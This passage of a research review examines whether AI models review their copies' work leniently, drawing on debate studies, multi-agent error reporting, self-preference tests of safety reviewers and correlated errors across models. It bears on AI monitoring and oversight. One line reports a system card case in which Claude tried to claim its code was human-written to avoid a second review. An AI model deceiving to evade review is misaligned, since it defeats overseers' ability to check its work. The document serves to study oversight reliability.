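The agent clearly deferred, since it abandoned an answer it had just argued for. It also didn't mention that its peer's conclusion contradicted the peer's own reasoning. But it might have missed that contradiction in anyone's text, so the example isn't evidence of special leniency towards a copy.

The debates show that models often defer to peers, but not that they defer more to copies of themselves. Every peer was a copy of the same model, even when the agents had different roles, and the prompts described it only as another agent, not as a copy. Measuring leniency toward copies would require showing a model the same faulty answer, attributed once to a copy of itself and once to another model.

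Models may also stick to their own answers more than the debates suggest. Choi and colleagues quoted the agent's previous answer in the same prompt as its peer's, after the words "This was your most recent opinion", instead of leaving it in the assistant's turn. If leniency depends on the message role, this setup would weaken it. Kumaran and colleagues left the earlier answer in the model's own turn in their latitude experiments, and Gemma 3 12B switched after disagreement less than half as often when it could see that answer. Agents may therefore defer to peers less often when their earlier answers stay in their own turns.

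### Reporting a teammate's error

Agents can also mention a peer's error without accepting it, and a careless measurement will count the mention as a failure. Rodrigues (2026) corrects an earlier version of the study for this reason in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

In the main task, three copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 plan a trip together. One plans each day, one books flights and hotels, and one advises on matters such as weather and restaurants. The booking agent's instructions contain the wrong destination and require it to include that destination in every update. In one condition the agents exchange no messages, and in another each agent reads everything the others write.

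The earlier version, released in June 2026, reported that sharing all messages raised the rate of false statements from 0.492 to 0.658, and concluded that one agent's error had contaminated the others. A later, unpublished round of tests found a similar rise, from 0.289 to 0.554. In that round, a judge model counted every statement that contradicted the facts of the trip as false. If a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge could count this as false, even though the planner had spotted the conflict.

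Rodrigues withdrew the claim of contamination and had three judge models from different companies score the saved outputs again. For each of six facts, they decided whether an output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed the wrong value to another source, gave the correct value or didn't mention the fact. The change in all mentions of wrong values then splits into two parts:

change in all mentions = change in assertions + change in attributed values

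0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

Sharing messages led to about 1.2 more mentions of wrong values per output, out of six facts. The whole increase came from reports of what others had said. The slight fall in assertions of wrong values was not distinguishable from zero. After Haiku planners and advisers had seen the booking agent's messages, none of their 50 outputs asserted the wrong destination, and 49 attributed it to another agent or source. When the agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, 2 of 40 such outputs asserted it.

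The result depends somewhat on how the judges decide. In an earlier check of the same 50 Haiku outputs, two judge models labeled each output as either adopting or reporting the error. One judge labeled 6 outputs as adopting it and the other labeled 7. Rodrigues later ran 40 new trials in each condition with Claude models as judges. Sharing messages lowered the rate of assertions by 0.0505 when both judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.0161 when either judge was enough. No person has yet checked the judges' labels.

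The attributed category also includes outputs that present the wrong value as one side of an unresolved conflict, so an agent can report the wrong destination without rejecting it. The prompts also told the agents to "flag the discrepancy explicitly". The study therefore shows that copies often report one another's errors when told to, but not what they do without such instructions or whether they would treat another model's error differently.

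These agents probably deferred less than the ones in the debates because they could check the claim. The planner could compare the booking agent's destination with the task it had received, whereas an agent debating a medical question had only its own opinion to check against. Similarly, when an error comes from an outside source, models reject a false sum more readily than a false answer to a hard exam question.

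### A label naming the author

The strongest reason to expect leniency towards another copy's text is that a model might favour text it believes its own kind wrote. Anthropic tested this on Claude models because its safety reviews could be too mild if a reviewer recognised another Claude model. The models read invented records of an agent at work and scored how safely the agent had behaved on a ten-point scale. In some records, the agent misled its user or gave itself extra permissions. The prompt said that either Claude or another leading model had produced the record. In fact, a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class wrote all the records. It was not one of the models tested, so no reviewer was judging its own writing.

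Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored records labelled as Claude's more leniently, but by less than 0.2 points. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was below 0.1 points and not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed some favouritism in three of four versions of the test.

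Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again has a section on self-preference. The September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead lists a section on "self-recognition bias".

A shift of 0.2 points out of ten is small, and proportionally smaller than the shift Chae and colleagues found when they told models that a set of story ingredients was their own. But "Claude" is the name of a family of models, so the label didn't identify the record's author as an exact copy of the reader. A higher score could also reflect a belief that Claude models usually behave safely, which might affect borderline cases even without loyalty to Claude. The test varied only the stated author, so it can't show whether a reader scores real peer text more kindly when it recognises the text or finds it familiar.

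Kumaran and colleagues came closer to testing a labelled transcript. In a control for their latitude experiments, they told Gemma 3 12B that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. They also told Gemma it could see this answer "above", so it was presumably still in Gemma's own earlier turn. The table compares this control with the main experiment.

| Stated author of the first answer | Changed answers, first answer hidden | Changed answers, first answer visible |
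|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Another model of similar size | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Labelling the answer as another model's removed the effect of seeing it, so Gemma kept the answer no more often when it was visible than when it was hidden. This fits the commitment view better than the view that the message role alone causes leniency, provided that the answer stayed in the assistant's turn.

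However, the prompt in this control also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The main experiment included no such warning about Gemma's own answer, so the warning may have made Gemma give the visible answer less weight. Telling Gemma in the main experiment that its own accuracy was unknown would test this. In addition, the task was a choice between two latitudes. A label that stops a model from favouring an earlier choice may not lead it to find a fault in a long piece of reasoning.

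Labels also help only when they are true. Anthropic's June card lists, among the model's shortcomings, a case in which, to avoid a second review, Claude tried to claim that its code came from a human.

### The untested combination

Each of these studies changed a different part of what the reader received:

| Study | Who really wrote the text | What the prompt said about the author | Where the text appeared |
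|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | A copy of the reader | Another agent, or nothing | In a prompt that also quoted the reader's own answer |
| Rodrigues | A copy of the reader | A teammate | In a message from the teammate |
| Anthropic | A different model | Claude or another leading model | In a record for review |
| Kumaran and colleagues, control | The reader itself | Another model of similar size | Apparently in the reader's own turn |

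None of these studies took text that another copy had really written, placed it in the model's own assistant turns, and told the model that a copy wrote it. This would happen if a program handed a half-finished task from one copy to another and explained the handover.

The result of such a test is hard to predict from the Gemma control, because a copy's answer is better evidence of what the reader would say than an unknown model's answer. If a visible answer raises the reader's confidence because the reader treats it as a sign of its own judgement, an answer labelled as a copy's should raise it about as much. If the reader favours only choices it regards as its own, labelling the answer as a copy's should remove the leniency, as labelling it as another model's did.

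The test would need both failing and working patches written by copies of the reader and placed in the reader's own turns. Without working patches, a reader that became suspicious of everything under a particular label would look like a better reviewer. The prompt would attribute each patch to the reader, to a copy of the reader or to a different model, with the same statement about the author's accuracy in every version. Repeating the trials with the patches in a user's message would separate the effect of the role from the effect of the label. The reader should not have already given its own answer, and its task should be to find faults rather than choose between two opinions, so that deference doesn't affect the results.

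## Which errors a second copy of the same model still misses

A second copy of a model will probably approve an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge, because it has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same gaps. This is likely even if a developer removes every suspected cause of leniency by presenting the faulty answer in a new conversation, inside a user's message, with no hint of who wrote it.

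### Wrong answers that a model would give again

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Verification Mirage*. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh conversation, without being told which model had written them.

On average, the six models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts half of another model's wrong answers, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means it accepts 90%.

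This apparent favouritism may arise simply because a model has little reason to reject an answer it would give itself. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, the models gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Familiar wording may add to the effect, since hiding an author's name doesn't hide the style.

GPT-5 did far better when it judged its own patches in a new conversation. Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. Checking a solution to an equation only requires substituting the number back in, which is easier than solving the equation. Checking an answer about an image often means reading the image again, with the same chance of misreading it. A fresh copy should therefore help most where checking takes less skill than answering.

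The models in the medical study did have some knowledge they weren't using. Jin and colleagues took cases where a model's second answer differed from the one it had accepted, and turned the difference into a narrow question about what the image showed. The same model then answered this question without seeing either earlier answer. The method caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

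### Separating favouritism from ignorance

Studies of self-preference have the same problem. In a typical study, a judge model chooses between its own answer and a rival's. To find unjustified votes, researchers look at questions where the judge's answer was worse. But the judge has already failed those questions, so it may pick the worse answer no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question that also lost to the rival's. The judge then compares the replacement with the same rival answer. The bias that remains is:

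corrected self-preference = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing the replacement

On exam questions from MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5% and the replacement answers about 35.2% of the time, a corrected preference of 0.3 percentage points. It judged these questions poorly, but it didn't favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and the replacements about 42.7% of the time, a corrected preference of 19.3 points.

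Roytburg and colleagues applied the correction to repeats of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the initial findings stayed statistically significant, and the correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some models, including larger Qwen2.5 models, still showed a clear bias. The results were similar but less precise when the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This check helps address the objection that a replacement might be more obviously wrong than the judge's own answer.

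The high odds ratios in the medical results may largely reflect the effect that Roytburg and colleagues subtract, because a model's own errors are all on questions it failed, whereas other models' errors include questions it could answer. The measure of self-attribution bias doesn't have this problem, because it compares two ratings of the same text.

### Starting a new conversation

Song (March 2026) reported in *Cross-Context Review* that a model reviews its work better in a fresh session, meaning a new conversation that doesn't include the one that produced the work. The study used 30 pieces that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One error was in a function for counting business days, which treated Saturday as a working day.

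A program matched the reviewers' findings against the list of planted errors. Recall is the share of planted errors that a review finds, and precision is the share of its findings that match a planted error. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a review of one piece lists four findings and two of them match planted errors, the review's precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, because precision would fall.

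Reviews done in a fresh session had an average F1 of 28.6%, compared with 24.6% for reviews done in the original conversation. Song called the difference significant, said the ranking held in all three runs, and concluded that the benefit came from separating the two conversations.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a second paper published in October, withdrew much of this. An audit of the records showed that in one of the three same-conversation runs, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output. Without that run, same-conversation reviews averaged 27.1%, which wasn't significantly different from 28.6%. Fresh sessions had come first among the same-model methods only in the first run, the run that the March report had used for its significance test.

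The comparison may also have missed leniency that depends on message role. According to the prompts Song gives, the same-conversation reviewer also received the faulty text in a user message, after the conversation that had produced the original. If so, the planted errors were outside the model's own messages in both conditions. In the first run, the program may also have undercounted correct findings in the fresh-session reviews, because it looked for Korean keywords and 20 of those 30 reviews were in English.

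When the model reviewed its work a second time in the same conversation, its F1 was only 21.7%, significantly below that of a single review in a fresh session. This result held up in the audit. A developer who wants a second review therefore seems better off running it in a new conversation.

Reviewing in a fresh session didn't noticeably change which errors Claude found. Song measured overlap as the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one found. The average overlap was 59.9% between a fresh-session review and a same-session review, and 52.2% between two fresh-session reviews.

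### Adding a different model

The October paper also tested reviewers from other companies. In the first run, one fresh-session Claude review of each piece found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one GPT-5.4 review of each found 64. Together they found 85 of the 150 (56.7%). Two fresh-session Claude reviews together found 42.7%. Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of their combined 85 errors, an overlap of 41.2%.

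Neither model found the other 65 errors. If their successes had been independent, we would expect the pair to have found about 96 errors instead of 85, so some errors were evidently hard for both.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a stronger reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the 145 errors for which Song had complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that wasn't significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also differed from Claude but was cheaper and less capable, had an F1 of only 24.0%. The models also had different strengths. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) and much lower on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%), although Song didn't test whether these differences were significant.

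The 56.7% figure also uses the best of Claude's three fresh-session runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song is the sole author of both papers and describes the remaining same-model records as unverified because they contain no raw model output. The advantage of mixed pairs is therefore plausible, but it needs independent replication.

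### Mistakes that different models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

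Kim and colleagues also showed that shared mistakes can look like favouritism. They used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This "judge" never read the other models' text, so leniency towards that text couldn't affect the scores. The method still inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially its relatives, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. A copy that gave identical answers would score 100%, however many were wrong.

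Asking many models and taking the majority answer still leaves errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

How much a second checker helps depends on both its accuracy and how far its errors overlap with the first one's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two checkers both accept a false claim:

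shared acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each checker accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and 1% of false claims get past both. If the second checker is a copy that always gives the same verdict as the first, ρ is 1 and 10% get past both, because the copy catches none of the errors the first one missed.

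Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using their internal activity to predict whether each would treat a claim as true. With one of their two prediction methods, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, the lower correlation reduces the share of false claims that both models accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the checker from the other family is weaker and accepts 20% of false claims, the share rises to 5.1%. In the study's measurements, mixing families made almost no difference: both models accepted 8.9% of false claims across families and 9.8% within them. With the other method, the share was slightly higher across families.

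Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a clearer benefit from using a checker from a different model family. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a solver's accuracy rose when they counted only the answers a checker had accepted. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from another family. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

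Lu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model gains little from checking its answer because it already checked its work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by older Llama and Qwen models.

More recent models show a large difference between checkers, though its cause is uncertain. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote scientific code, which GPT-5.6 Terra and Haiku itself each reviewed eight times. Terra flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and Haiku about 26%, but Terra also flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, twice Haiku's rate. Dong warns that the gap doesn't measure self-preference, because the two models differed in their settings and in how readily they flagged anything.

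Dong also found errors that more knowledge might not have revealed. On general programming tasks, reviewers from three model families all missed 57 faulty programs. Two models later judged that in 44 of these cases the task description didn't settle what the program should do. The reviewers never saw the tests, which required one particular behaviour.

### Errors that become harder to see

Information can also disappear as agents pass work along. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents to write financial reports. The researcher took figures from company filings, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer turned these into prose, and the reviewer checked the result for consistency. After the first step, a program replaced 346 correct figures with false ones.

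In an example about Boeing, the researcher gives a cost of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption. The reviewer, who has no access to the filing, approves the report as well reasoned.

Singh and Pawar had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims after each step, also without the filings:

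| After which agent | What happens to the false figure | Detected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Stands as a plain figure | 72.0% |
| Analyst | Enters calculations | 60.4% |
| Writer | Becomes part of an explanation in prose | 53.2% |
| Reviewer | Remains in the approved report | 50.9% |

Detection of the planted errors fell by 21.1 percentage points, with more than half of the fall at the first handover. In the final reports, 23.7% of the planted errors were missed by both GPT-4o and a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones. The same outside judge read every stage, so leniency can't explain the fall. Even a strict second copy of the writer or the reviewer would not have had the filings either.

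However, the percentages are based on all 346 false figures, including any that an agent dropped. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7% of the false figures were still in the final reports. Part of the measured fall may therefore come from errors disappearing rather than becoming harder to see.

When a program checked figures against the correct values after every handover, the share of false figures in the final Gemini reports was 16.2%, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking early, because no agent was left to correct the errors found at the end. The experiment also covers only financial figures and a single chain of older models.

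### Errors in strangers' papers

Models miss many errors even when they have the information needed to find them and no reason to favour the author. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Almost all the errors contradicted something else in the same paper. For example, an abstract might claim a method was 2.5 times as fast when the results gave 2.25.

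Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and neither found any that reversed the direction of a trend. Adding an instruction to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised the share found to 22.2%, so the models could recognise some errors that they hadn't looked for.

Listing the authors' affiliation as a prestigious or an obscure university made no difference to how many errors the models found. The models generally scored unaltered papers high, with averages of 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10 for every group. This included clear rejections, which human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average.

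These two models found only 12% of the errors in papers by strangers, so a copy that found 12% of its peer's errors would be doing no worse. The rates may not hold for newer models, and in Alharbi's study the same model, Pixtral-Large, proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged which errors the reviews had found. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 92.1% of them.
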